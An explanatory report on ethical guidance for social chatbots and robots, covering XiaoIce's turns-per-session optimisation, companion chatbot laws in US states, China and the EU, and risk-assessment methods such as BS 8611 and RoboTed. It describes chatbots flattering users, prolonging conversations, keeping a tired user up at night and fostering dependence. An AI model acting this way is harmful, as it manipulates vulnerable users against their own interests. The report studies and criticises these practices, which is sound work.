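# Ethical guidelines for designing social chatbots and robots that interact with millions of people

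## What social chatbots and robots are, and why scale matters

A social chatbot is a program that converses with people for company, support or enjoyment, not only to complete a task. Social robots play a similar part in people's lives. Ethical guidelines for both set out what designers owe to the people who talk to these systems. "Designers" means everyone who decides how a system behaves, including engineers, product managers and executives. The operator is the company that offers the system to the public, and it may have licensed the underlying model from another firm.

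Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote the first well-known chatbot, Eliza, in 1966. It imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what the user typed. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (Shum, He and Li, 2018) reports that many users still believed a real person was answering. Most of the conversational systems that followed did tasks such as booking flights and, later, setting reminders. Shum and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, distinguish social chatbots from these systems by their purpose. An assistant like Siri should finish the task and end the conversation as fast as it can, while a social chatbot continues the conversation by bringing up new topics, because people come to it to talk.

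A companion chatbot is a social chatbot that sustains a relationship with a user over many conversations. Replika, which launched in 2017, lets people choose their companion's name, its appearance and whether it is a friend or a romantic partner. Replika grew from 2 million users in early 2018 to over 30 million by August 2024, according to *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026). Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters, had 21 million user accounts when it went to auction in bankruptcy in late 2026, according to The News International's report on the sale (2026). A social robot is a physical machine, sometimes a toy, that interacts with people through speech, expression, movement or touch. Long-standing examples include Paro, a robotic seal, and AIBO, Sony's robot dog.

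OpenAI sells ChatGPT, the largest system that people use for company, mainly as an assistant. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026, according to Adam Fry, OpenAI's head of consumer products, as cited in IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). How many of them want company is much less certain. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), based on a survey of Americans that Elon University conducted in May 2026 for the Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports that 27% of adult internet users had used a chatbot for a social or personal purpose in the previous six months. That definition is broad enough to include using a chatbot for amusement. Only a fifth of this group, or about one in twenty adult internet users, had turned to a chatbot when lonely, though 31% of the group considered theirs a friend. Within the group, 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI.

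Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) reports that the companies behind the general-purpose chatbots call companion use rare. It also cites a US and UK survey in which under 10% of people aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond with an AI system, and no other age group had a higher share. But even 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users is 12 million people.

### How a language model learns to please

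Most current social chatbots run on a large language model, and much of their behaviour comes from how developers train it. The model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. After each prediction, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word that actually came next more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text, and it continues a threat as readily as a message of comfort. Developers then tune it on sample conversations until it answers like a helpful partner. The next stage, preference tuning, starts with people reading two replies to the same message and picking the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score replies. In the standard formula, the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^(b−a)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal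 scores mean an even chance, and a two-point lead means about 88%. Finally, developers adjust the language model to produce high-scoring replies, usually with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

Some variants skip the reward model and learn directly from the choices, and others use another AI system as the judge. In all of them, the model learns to favour responses the judges liked at the time, which may differ from what benefits a person over a year. For instance, people tend to like being told they are right, which is one source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. The operator can then add a written persona, a memory of past chats and further tuning on its own users' reactions.

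### XiaoIce

Microsoft released XiaoIce in China in May 2014, and within 72 hours people had added it to 1.5 million chat groups. It retrieved replies from a store of human exchanges, generated others with a neural network, and ranked the candidates. It also kept a profile of each user, with age, gender, interests and current emotional state. Its makers, Zhou, Gao and colleagues, reported in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* that by July 2018 it had 660 million users on more than 40 platforms in five countries. They were counting subscribers, so presumably far fewer people talked to it in any given week. In a paper finished only months earlier, Shum and colleagues had put the total at more than 100 million unique users.

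The team measured success by conversation turns per session, the average number of turns that the user and the chatbot exchange in one sitting. This measures engagement, or how much people use a product. Shum and colleagues expected a web search to take one turn, a personal assistant one to three, a task such as travel planning three to seven, and a social chatbot ten or more. The first generation of XiaoIce averaged 5. The sixth, in July 2018, averaged 23, compared with 14.6 for the best Amazon Alexa systems at the time and 9 for conversations between humans in the team's own user study.

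The team also used turns per session as its optimisation target. Zhou and colleagues describe a chat as a chain of decisions. At each turn, the system registers the state of the conversation, selects a skill or a reply, and receives a reward that depends on how the user responds. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected number of turns. In practice, the team worked by trial and error, giving different versions to different users and comparing the results, commonly on turns per session and the number of active users. This optimisation also affected individual replies. In one exchange that Shum and colleagues present as good design, a user asks what time it is. XiaoIce has the answer but first says something else to draw the user out, then gives the time and asks whether the user is planning a trip.

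XiaoIce's longest text conversation on record, in China, ran to 7,151 turns over 29 hours and 33 minutes, or about four turns a minute. The XiaoIce team checked with the users in the record conversations that no second bot was involved. Shum and colleagues took long sessions like this one to demonstrate XiaoIce's value to people in their daily lives. But such sessions could equally be a sign that the user was in trouble, and it is impossible to tell which from the number of turns alone.

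### What worried its makers

Zhou and colleagues did see the problem, and they set out four ethical concerns. The first was privacy. XiaoIce had access to people's emotional lives, and the team held that users should control who learns what: a man passed over for promotion may tell his friends, but probably not his colleagues, and hardly a telemarketer. (The Japanese version, Rinna, was meanwhile steering a hungry user towards a grocery coupon.)

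They also held that the user is in control unless the system detects that she may harm herself or someone else. They had in mind a user who cuts herself off from the world by talking only to XiaoIce. Sessions therefore timed out after 30 minutes, to force a short break for the user's health, and the system could suggest sleep to someone who tried to start a long conversation at two in the morning.

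The third issue was users' expectations. XiaoIce had a "perfect" personality that no human has, and the team feared that people who talked to it for very long might become addicted. They responded by making clear that it was a machine, explaining what it could and could not do, and using it to connect people with one another. Under the last heading, machine learning for good, they listed several safeguards. They cleaned the data from which XiaoIce drew its replies, wrote stock answers by hand to avoid offensive ones, and hand-coded the rules for most specialised skills. They conceded that these safeguards could not cover everything, since even "Yes" can offend in the wrong context.

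These worries are sensible, but the measures against them look weak. An average session of 23 turns lasts about six minutes at the pace of the record conversation, and about 21 minutes at the much slower pace of a sample chat that Shum and colleagues print (34 turns in 31 minutes). Either way, the typical session ends before the timeout applies, so the rule barely reduced the team's main metric. It did affect the extreme sessions, as it should, but a person can take a short break every half hour and still talk to a chatbot all night.

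That sample chat is hard to reconcile with the advice about bedtime. It begins after midnight, with a user who says she is tired. XiaoIce detects that her mood has dropped and, instead of ending the conversation, keeps asking questions until she opens up about her boyfriend. The authors report that she felt much better by the end, and perhaps she did. But the system keeps a tired user up even in a chat they chose to show it at its best.

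Shum and colleagues ended their paper by calling for ethical guidelines and fail-safe mechanisms, so that AI systems "do not disadvantage or harm anyone, physically or mentally". They wrote that designers have social and ethical responsibilities because social chatbots reach so many people. Zhou and colleagues repeated the call in nearly the same words. Yet both teams were optimising a metric that rises with longer conversations, even when a lonely person is talking all night.

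Zhou and colleagues make part of the case for this metric. They averaged turns per session over one to six months, so short-term tricks did not work. A bot that keeps asking what the user means may lengthen today's chat, but people stop coming back. They also added skills that complete tasks quickly and so shorten sessions, on the theory that usefulness builds trust. This shows that the score fell when the chatbot bored people, but not that it fell when the chatbot harmed them. Someone who has come to depend on a chatbot returns every day and stays for hours, which raises the score over six months as surely as over one evening. Whether engagement can stand in for a user's welfare depends on how often the two diverge, which the team's headline numbers don't measure.

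### Mental harm and disadvantage

The call for guidelines names two things to prevent besides physical injury. One is mental harm, which is damage to a person's psychological health or functioning, ranging from distress and dependence to delusion and suicide. *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes the case of a 14-year-old boy in Florida who died by suicide in 2024 after months of intimate conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, alleging that the platform had caused his breakdown and death. Self-reports suggest that milder forms of harm are far more common. In the Elon University survey, 15% of people who used chatbots socially said their chatbot sometimes made them feel less in touch with reality.

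Disadvantage means leaving some people worse off than others, through poorer service, stereotyping or exclusion. If a chatbot recognises despair in standard English but misses it in a regional dialect, speakers of that dialect get worse help. None of them can tell, because the fault shows only when somebody compares the two groups. Designers can also cause disadvantage while pursuing a reasonable goal. To choose a persona for XiaoIce in China, the team identified "desired" users, whose chats contained no swearing, bullying or improper requests. Most were young women, so the team made XiaoIce an 18-year-old girl who is always sympathetic and affectionate. That may have kept conversations polite, but it also presented hundreds of millions of people with a young woman who never loses her temper and is always available.

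### Rare harms among millions

Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one in 100,000 users each year. With 100 million users, it would harm 1,000 people a year. A therapist who saw 50 clients a year and carried the same risk would harm one client every 2,000 years on average, which is too rare for anyone to write a rule about.

Careful designers could easily miss a harm that affects one user in 100,000 a year. If they followed 1,000 people for a year before release, and cases were independent, the chance of seeing no cases would be 0.99999 to the power of 1,000, or about 99%. For a 95% chance of seeing even one case, they would need about 300,000 participants, and they could not tell from one case whether the chatbot had caused it.

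The average risk can also be much lower than the risk to some users. If all the harm falls on the most vulnerable 1% of users, their risk is one in 1,000, and a trial that recruits healthy volunteers may include none of them.

Scale multiplies the benefits of chatbots as well as the harms. In the Elon University survey, 77% of social users said they often or sometimes felt better after talking to a chatbot, and 16% said they felt worse. If a system comforts tens of millions of people, 1,000 serious harms do not by themselves prove that it should not exist; people accept medicines on similar terms. But the makers of a medicine have to look for rare harms and act on those they find, however many people the medicine helps. Chatbot designers have an additional reason to look, because their 1,000 cases would be scattered over many towns and countries, where each family or doctor would see only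 one and have no cause to suspect a pattern. The operator holds the conversations and is often the only party able to notice the pattern.

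## What existing guidelines, standards and laws ask for

Designers of social chatbots have much more written guidance today than in 2018, when the XiaoIce team called for guidelines. Some of it consists of principles, which state an aim, such as treating people fairly, and leave the designer to decide how to achieve it. Voluntary standards go further and set out procedures, but a company that follows every step can still make a bad decision. Laws are binding, and they usually specify who can sue or fine an operator that breaks them. But they also contain phrases such as "reasonable measures", whose meaning stays unclear until regulators and courts have dealt with some cases.

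Microsoft's 2018 principles and New York law both cover telling people that they are talking to a machine, but the law is more specific. The principles ask developers to be transparent about using a bot. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (New York State Legislature, 2025) requires operators to notify the user at the start of a conversation (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours while it continues. The timing is easy to check, but a chatbot could comply and still tell a lonely user between notices that it loves him.

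### Voluntary guidance

Microsoft's *Responsible bots* (2018) came from the company that made XiaoIce. As Packt Hub lists them, its ten guidelines tell developers to:

- state the bot's purpose, and take special care if it will affect matters such as health or employment
- be open about using a bot
- hand over to a human when the conversation exceeds the bot's competence
- respect cultural norms and guard against misuse
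- make the bot reliable
- treat people fairly
- respect privacy
- handle data securely
- make the bot accessible
- accept responsibility

Microsoft said its ten guidelines for bots were all about trust, since people will not use technology they distrust. That reasoning fits the company's own example, a bot that takes pizza orders and should avoid religion and politics, better than it fits a companion chatbot, because a user who has become dependent on a companion may trust it completely. None of the ten headings mentions dependence or the time people spend talking to a bot. Microsoft called the list a work in progress and said it had more questions than answers.

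The IEEE, an international association of engineers that writes technical standards, deals with emotions more directly in IEEE 7014 (2024), a standard on the ethics of emulated empathy that is free to download. The standard covers systems that attempt to emulate aspects of human empathy, from development to decommissioning. A system emulates empathy when it detects or responds to a person's emotions in a way that resembles empathy. XiaoIce did both with the tired user who wrote to it after midnight.

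In February 2026 the IEEE approved an extension, 7014.1. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for Ethical Considerations of Emulated Empathy* (2026) deals with general-purpose AI products that companies market as empathic partners, companions, personal AI, co-pilots, agents or assistants. That wording takes in ChatGPT as well as Replika. In the IEEE's vocabulary, a standard contains requirements that a company must meet before it can claim to conform, while a recommended practice sets out what the IEEE prefers. So the document closer to companion chatbots is also the softer one. The dates show how slowly committees move compared with products. Work on 7014 began in June 2019 and lasted almost five years, and the IEEE authorised the extension two months before it had approved the original. (Robot designers also have BS 8611, a British standard on ethical hazards.)

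The most specific voluntary guidance is the Social AI Design Code in *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the University of Southern California and the University of California, Berkeley. The researchers held two listening sessions with more than 30 psychologists and consulted trust-and-safety staff at several leading AI companies. They also worked with lawyers from cases in which young chatbot users had died by suicide or become sexually involved with a chatbot.

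The code's first principle is that a chatbot should be upfront and consistent about not being human. It should say what it is when asked, and drop its character if the user shows signs of dependence. It should avoid slang, fake hesitations and phrases like "we humans" unless the user has asked for role play. It may use voice calls, surprise messages and push notifications only if an informed adult has explicitly requested them.

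The second principle is that designers should protect intimacy between people. The chatbot should not invent a life story, express feelings or use romantic language unless the user asks for role play. It should not flatter or agree more than a polite human would. When a user is lonely or has fallen out with someone, it should encourage human relationships and not offer itself as a substitute.

The third principle rules out features that prolong use without helping the user, including cliffhangers, invitations to come back, excessive notifications and more warmth than the request called for. Under this principle, designers should also support people who want to limit their time. XiaoIce's delayed answer to the user who asked the time would violate it.

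The evidence behind the code is indirect. Huang and colleagues rely partly on research into human relationships, which links liking to self-disclosure, returned affection, agreement and flattery. They do not claim that a single bad reply harms anyone, and they concede that the court cases are too few to establish the risk statistically. They respond that companies commonly recall other products after a few deaths. That is a good reason for caution, but designers can't tell from it how much harm the code would prevent.

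Each requirement is a default that an informed adult may override. This respects adults' choices but doesn't settle the hardest case, someone who installs Replika and picks a romantic partner. That person has arguably already asked for role play. If so, much of the second principle no longer applies. The chatbot must still drop its character when the user shows signs of dependence, but the designer has to decide how strong those signs must be.

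AI companies also publish rules for their own models, which they can change at any time. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, released in January 2026, allows Claude to support a person who relies on it emotionally, while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. This test is more flexible than the Design Code's but harder to apply, because a dependent user may be unable to reflect.

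### The American state laws

Twelve US states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. Since then, New York and California have added stricter rules for children (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

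Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*, point out that the laws make the company that offers a chatbot to the public (the operator) responsible for it, whichever model it runs on. All twelve laws require operators to disclose that the user is talking to AI and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Several also prohibit operators from letting a chatbot pose as a mental health professional, and Colorado's law extends this ban to dietitians and attorneys. Most of the other duties concern minors.

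Even the duty to disclose that a chatbot is not human varies between laws. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a notice to adults only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. An operator could argue that nobody who downloads an app called an AI companion is misled. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), the House text of that state's law, rules out this argument by requiring a notice at the start and every three hours. It also requires reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human, including when someone asks.

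MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) compares how often states require chatbots to give users reminders. Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York and Rhode Island require them every three hours for everyone. Connecticut and Washington require them every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. California, Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require recurring reminders only for minors.

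Three hours is a long time between reminders. XiaoIce forced a break after 30 minutes. Its longest conversation lasted 29 and a half hours and would have included nine reminders at three-hour intervals. But someone who talks to a chatbot for an hour every morning and two hours every night would see only the opening notice.

### China's interim measures

China's rules regulate more of the design. The Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services took effect on 15 July 2026. According to a full translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), they apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to offer the public continuing emotional interaction. They exempt customer service, work assistants, education and similar uses that involve no such interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules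 for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) concludes that the measures probably do not apply to providers based abroad.

Article 10 forbids providers from making it an aim of the service to replace social contact, control users psychologically, or make them dependent or addicted. Article 8 forbids providers from pandering to users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. Both rules protect adults as well as children. Providers must tell users that they are interacting with AI, and remind them, for example with a pop-up, when the provider detects signs of excessive dependence. Providers must also remind every user about usage time after every two hours of continuous use. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly, and the provider may not prolong the conversation to keep them there.

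The measures also let users copy or delete their chat history, and providers need users' separate consent before training a model on sensitive personal information from their conversations. Providers must carry out a safety assessment and submit it to the provincial authorities before launch, and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment covers how long people use the service, how old they are, and how the provider handles emergencies. Few of the American laws contain anything similar, although Levy reports that California now requires risk assessments and independent audits where children are concerned.

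The highest fine, for violations that damage someone's life or health, is only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000). The regulators' main power is to suspend new registrations or order a service to close. Companies appear to have taken this threat seriously. *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (Yang, 2026) reports that Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three of China's largest AI platforms, suspended features including customised romantic partners and recreations of the dead. The measures forbid virtual partners only for minors, so the platforms went further than the law required on this point.

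One weakness of the measures as guidance is that Article 8 also bans content that violates "socialist core values", which puts political censorship in the same list as protection from self-harm. The Chinese scholars Dong and Wang (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the core concepts need better definitions, that it is unclear which companies in the supply chain bear the duties, and that the rules on vulnerable users should take account of mental condition.

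### The EU AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act covers companion chatbots under its general rules, not a separate regime. Article 5 bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour, leading them to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also bans, on similar terms, exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person.

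Under the Act as adopted, the bans apply from February 2025 and the disclosure duty from August 2026. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) lists the Digital Omnibus, an EU package of amendments, among the changes companies need to follow, so designers should check the current consolidated text.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act protects adults, unlike most of the American rules on manipulation, but its threshold is high. The Act's preamble allows for harm that accumulates over time, but a regulator would still have to show that a particular technique distorted the user's decisions. That is difficult when a person has just talked to a chatbot a little more each week.

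The table sets out what an adult user can expect under six of these instruments.

| Duty | Microsoft, 2018 | Social AI Design Code | California, SB 243 | Washington, HB 2225 (House text) | China's interim measures | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose that it is AI | Yes | When asked, and on signs of dependence | If a reasonable person would be misled | At the start and every three hours | Yes, and again on signs of dependence | Unless obvious |
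| Help limit time | No | Support users' own limits | Minors only | No separate duty | Reminder every two hours | No |
| Avoid fostering dependence | No | Yes, by default | No | Minors only | Yes | Only through the bans on manipulation and exploitation |
| Respond to a crisis | Hand over to a human when out of its depth | No specific duty | Protocol and referral | Protocol and referral | Intervene and alert a contact | No specific duty |
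| Protect chat data | Privacy and security | No | Not in this law | Not in this law | Copying, deletion, limits on training | Mainly in separate data law |
| Assess safety before launch | No formal procedure | No | Not in this law | No | Yes | For high-risk systems |
| Enforcement | None | None | Lawsuits by injured users | Consumer protection law | Fines, suspension, closure | Fines and orders from regulators |

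### Which products count

Guidelines, standards and laws differ in what they cover. California's definition is based on capability. It includes chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. Before the bill became law, Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned that it could cover a study helper that encourages students. Tobey and colleagues count five states whose broader definitions cover any bot that simulates human conversation. Whether the IEEE's extension applies depends on how a company markets its product, while the Chinese measures apply where there is continuing emotional interaction.

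An airline's customer-service bot might remember regular passengers and sympathize with them over cancelled flights. California exempts such a bot if the airline uses it only for customer service. The House text in Washington denies that exemption to a bot that sustains a relationship and tends to stir people's emotions, so the airline might have to comply there.

A law limited to products sold as companions would miss most social use of chatbots, because most of the social users in the Elon University survey had used ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant. A law that covers every chatbot would show recurring notices to people who only want help with a spreadsheet. Covering chatbots based on their capabilities seems the best of these compromises, though it leaves companies unsure whether their own product qualifies.

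### Whether attachment may be the aim

Suppose a company sells adults a romantic companion chatbot that tells users it missed them. California's SB 243 allows this if the company meets its duties on disclosure and crises. The House text in Washington bans romantic bonding and prompting users to return for companionship, but only when the users are minors. The Design Code lets an adult ask for a romantic role, but the chatbot must drop that role if the user shows signs of dependence.

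China's measures permit products that offer romance but not products that aim to make users dependent. They even encourage companionship for older people, so attachment itself is not banned. In practice, attachment and dependence are hard to separate. A company that measures success by daily return visits can truthfully say it doesn't aim to make users dependent while rewarding every design change that makes them more so, so a regulator would have to look at what the company optimises.

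### The objection to a patchwork

Critics of state regulation argue that so many different rules burden developers without protecting users. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states and describes state regulation as increasingly fragmented. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) warns that companies already complying with California's law should not assume they comply with Washington's or Oregon's. Complying with each state's law separately is expensive for a small operator. The federal government has sided with the critics. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*.

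Complying with the different state laws looks less burdensome when they are compared in detail. Eichen and Leong find the laws "more alike than they are different", and MultiState sees the states moving towards a consensus. The disclosure rules differ mainly in degree, so an operator can follow the strictest version everywhere. It could tell every user at the start that they are talking to an AI, remind adults every three hours and minors every hour, and never let the chatbot claim to be human. It would still need legal advice on scope and reporting, but not a different chatbot for each state.

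The complaint about protection is harder to answer, because for adults most of the state laws regulate notices and crisis referrals but not what the operator optimises. The XiaoIce team could have complied with SB 243 and still maximised turns per session. IAPP's *As chatbots go mainstream, new laws proliferate* describes a federal bill that would repeat the states' most common ideas, with transparency, mental health safeguards and a break after three hours. A single national law with those provisions would protect adults little better, so the patchwork is not the cause of this gap.

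Rules that do address dependence are criticized instead for being too vague. Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) objects to vague definitions and asks for testable requirements based on concrete product features. That criticism is fair for phrases like "excessive praise", but some of the rules are concrete. The House text in Washington targets chatbots that simulate loneliness or guilt when a minor wants to end the conversation, and China's Article 19 forbids providers from obstructing a user who asks to leave. A tester can check either rule by saying goodbye to the chatbot a thousand times and counting how often it tries to keep the conversation going.

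## Assessing ethical risks before building

After people noticed the harm in products already on sale, China banned chatbots from obstructing users who try to leave a conversation. Designers of a new chatbot or robot also have to look for harms that no law mentions yet, preferably while the design is still easy to change. An ethical risk assessment is a structured search for such harms, much like the assessments that safety engineers have long made of machines and medical devices. In *RoboTed*, Winfield and Winkle (2020) show how to extend the engineers' method to psychological, social and environmental harm.

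Suppose a team plans a companion chatbot that sends a message to anyone who has been silent for a day. The assessment would go roughly like this:

1. Identify the hazards. The message might reach someone who is trying to use the app less.
2. Judge how likely the harm is, and how severe. Perhaps many users would feel a little guilty and a few would give up on cutting down.
3. Choose a mitigation. The team could switch the messages off by default, or drop them.
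4. Decide how to verify that the mitigation works. The team could set up a trial with and without the messages, and count how many users keep to a time limit they set themselves.
5. Repeat the assessment during user trials, after release, and whenever the product or its users change.

### BS 8611

The 2016 edition of BS 8611, the British Standards Institution (BSI) guide to the ethical design of robots, defines an ethical harm as anything likely to damage people's psychological well-being, or the well-being of society and the environment. An ethical hazard is a possible source of such harm. An ethical risk is the probability that the harm will happen, given the "frequency and severity of exposure" to the hazard. If a lonely man talks to a robot all day, the hazard might be the robot's constant availability, and the harm might be losing touch with his friends. The risk is the probability that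 he will lose touch with them, given how much he uses the robot.

The definition of risk attaches severity to the exposure rather than the harm, so a literal reading makes a likely annoyance a greater risk than an unlikely death. A team does better to record each harm's likelihood and severity separately.

The 2016 edition of BS 8611 lists 20 hazards in four categories: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The societal hazards include deception, addiction, loss of privacy and anthropomorphism (attributing human qualities to a machine). According to a trade-press summary, *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), a table pairs hazards with mitigations and ways to verify them, such as user validation, expert guidance and software verification. Designers should make ethical risks "as low as reasonably practicable", and a robot should pose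 no more risk than a human doing the same job. That comparison is hard to make for a companion chatbot because no human friend talks to millions of people.

The current edition of BS 8611 dates from 2023. BSI (2023) lists its main changes as updates to the table of hazards, Clause 5 and Clause 7. In the 2016 edition, Clause 5 covered ethical guidelines and engaging the public, and Clause 7 covered verification and validation. BSI's *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices*, the project page for the revision, says that new types of robot had brought new hazards and warns that the suggested mitigations may not be enough in every situation.

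The 2016 edition did not address autonomous systems without a body, so chatbot designers have to adapt it. No one can claim to comply with it, because it offers guidance and sets no requirements.

### RoboTed, a bear on paper

RoboTed is a hypothetical smart teddy bear that recognises its owner's face, responds to hugs, tells stories and sings. It also has a child-minder function that lets parents watch, listen and speak through the bear. Winfield and Winkle found 13 hazards in RoboTed, which they sorted into physical, psychological, privacy and security, and environmental risks. They rated four of the risks high, eight medium and one low.

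One medium risk was that a child might become addicted to RoboTed, playing with it obsessively and neglecting her family. Winfield and Winkle suggested exploring a function in which the bear announces that it needs to sleep. This is appealing because it makes the limit part of the game. But XiaoIce's 30-minute timeout barely affected typical sessions, and a child might just wait for her bear to wake up. The RoboTed tables stop at the third step and have no column for the fourth, verification. A team could test the function by timing play over several weeks in homes with and without it, and asking parents what the child did instead of playing.

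A child might also come to believe that RoboTed has feelings for her. Designers can reduce this risk by making sure the chatbot never says things like "I like you" or "Why are you sad?" A storytelling bear hardly needs such lines, but a companion chatbot that never asked why someone was sad would lose much of its appeal, so its designers face a harder choice.

The child-minder function created two of the high risks. A child could not tell whether her parents were listening, so she might tell the bear a secret while they were listening, or something she wanted them to hear while they were not. Using the parents' voices in this mode would help. Parents might also come to rely on the bear to look after the child, and Winfield and Winkle saw no adequate safeguard against this. They recommended removing the function.

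The best argument for assessing risks early is that removing a function from a design takes almost no work, while removing it after launch breaks a promise to every family that bought the bear for that function. The decision to remove it was also easy for the two academics because they weren't selling the bear. *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022), a longer version of the study, leaves open whether a company that adopted every mitigation could still make an adequate return.

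### Finding hazards that a checklist misses

The assessment is subjective, so two teams could find different hazards in the same design, and neither could know that it had found them all. BS 8611's list is a good start, but it omits several hazards found in the RoboTed exercise, including weak security. Winfield and colleagues also assessed a real product, Purrble, a plush toy that helps children calm down by having them soothe it. They realised that a child who came to depend on Purrble could become more anxious when the batteries died.

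Guide words can help a team imagine risks more systematically. Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2024), in *EHAZOP*, borrowed this technique from safety engineering. Participants take each function of a robot and ask what would happen if users got more or less of it than they expected, got it early, late or never, or got the opposite. The researchers tried this on Ari, a humanoid robot, which they imagined offering a video call with a relative whenever it detected loneliness. The guide word "more" led them to consider a user who is not lonely but begins to doubt her feelings because the robot keeps suggesting that she is. They did not find this hazard in the 2023 edition of BS 8611.

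The workshop identified 21 applications of hazards, and its participants felt positive about the method. But the participants were the paper's five authors, who acknowledge that this may have biased the results.

Designers of companion chatbots can also start from *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025), which describes 18 potentially harmful traits and gives possible causes and harms for each of the main ones. One trait is that the relationship has no natural end, which leaves some users feeling guilty about deleting the app. The paper describes most of these causal links as hypotheses, so a team should treat them as candidates for its own list of risks.

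IEEE 7000, a standard approved in 2021 for addressing ethical concerns during system design, starts from what people value. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) describes how the team and a broad group of stakeholders ask three questions, each taken from a tradition in moral philosophy. What good and bad consequences would the system have if people used it at scale? How would it affect their character in the long run? Which of the team's own principles does it put at stake?

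The question about character suits social chatbots well. Spiekermann and Winkler report that in 2017 the American Alexa answered "I am so sad" by saying it wished it had arms to cuddle the user. The Russian assistant Yandex replied, "No one said life is a fun event." Children who grew up with one or the other might learn different things about sadness.

After ranking the values, the team turns each into a requirement, identifies what threatens the requirement, and designs a control against the threat. If the value is honesty, the requirement might be that after a week, nine in ten users can correctly say whether the assistant has a body or feelings. The reply about cuddling threatens that requirement, and the control is to write comforting replies that don't claim a body or feelings. The team records each value, requirement, threat and control in a value register, so that people who join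 later can find out why a reply was written that way.

Most of the evidence that this works comes from case studies by its own developers, including Spiekermann, who was vice-chair of the standard. The chief technology officer of UNICEF's Yoma platform told them that the method changed 80–85% of how one designs a system, and that he would use it again. Managers at a telemedicine company that had already settled on its business purpose were much less willing to change course. Companies are also free to ignore the standard, and *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) points out that this may limit its effect on large-scale risks.

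### A register for 10 million users

A risk register is the table where a team records its assessment. The short example below uses invented figures for an invented companion chatbot with 10 million users.

| Hazard | People harmed per year | Severity | Mitigation | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An update changes the companion's personality | 1% (100,000) | Mild upset | Announce updates; keep the old version available for a time | Survey random users before and after an update |
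| The chatbot encourages a user's delusion | One in a million (10) | Grave: psychosis, injury or death | Train it to question such beliefs gently and suggest help | Clinicians play deluded users; staff review every serious complaint |
| Someone else reads the chats on a shared phone | One in 2,000 (5,000) | From embarrassment to violence | Passcode; discreet notifications | Trial with people who share phones |

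Whether the team should work first on the updates or the delusions depends on how much worse it considers a grave harm than a mild upset. If each mild upset counts as one unit of harm and each grave harm as *w* units, updates score 100,000 × 1 = 100,000 a year and delusions score 10 × *w*. The two scores are equal when *w* is 10,000. Updates come first by ten to one if *w* is 1,000, and delusions come first by the same margin if *w* is 100,000.

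Many risk assessments hide this choice by rating likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplying them. Suppose a 1% chance rates 4 for likelihood and a one-in-a-million chance rates 1. Updates, with a severity of 1, score 4 × 1 = 4, and delusions, with a severity of 5, score 1 × 5 = 5. If the team redraws the likelihood bands so that 1% rates 5, the two hazards tie. By setting the bands and severity ratings, the team has decided how much ten people's lives weigh against 100,000 bad moods without discussing it.

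It is better to argue about the weight openly. If a mild upset lasts an hour, 10,000 of them add up to 10,000 hours. Someone who dies at 20 may lose 60 years, or more than 500,000 hours, so a death outweighs 10,000 upsets even if an hour of lost life counts for no more than an hour of mild upset. A psychotic episode lasting three months takes up about 2,200 hours, and it would outweigh them if each hour were five times as bad. On most reasonable weightings, then, the team should deal with the delusions first. (If announcing updates takes an afternoon, it should do that as well.)

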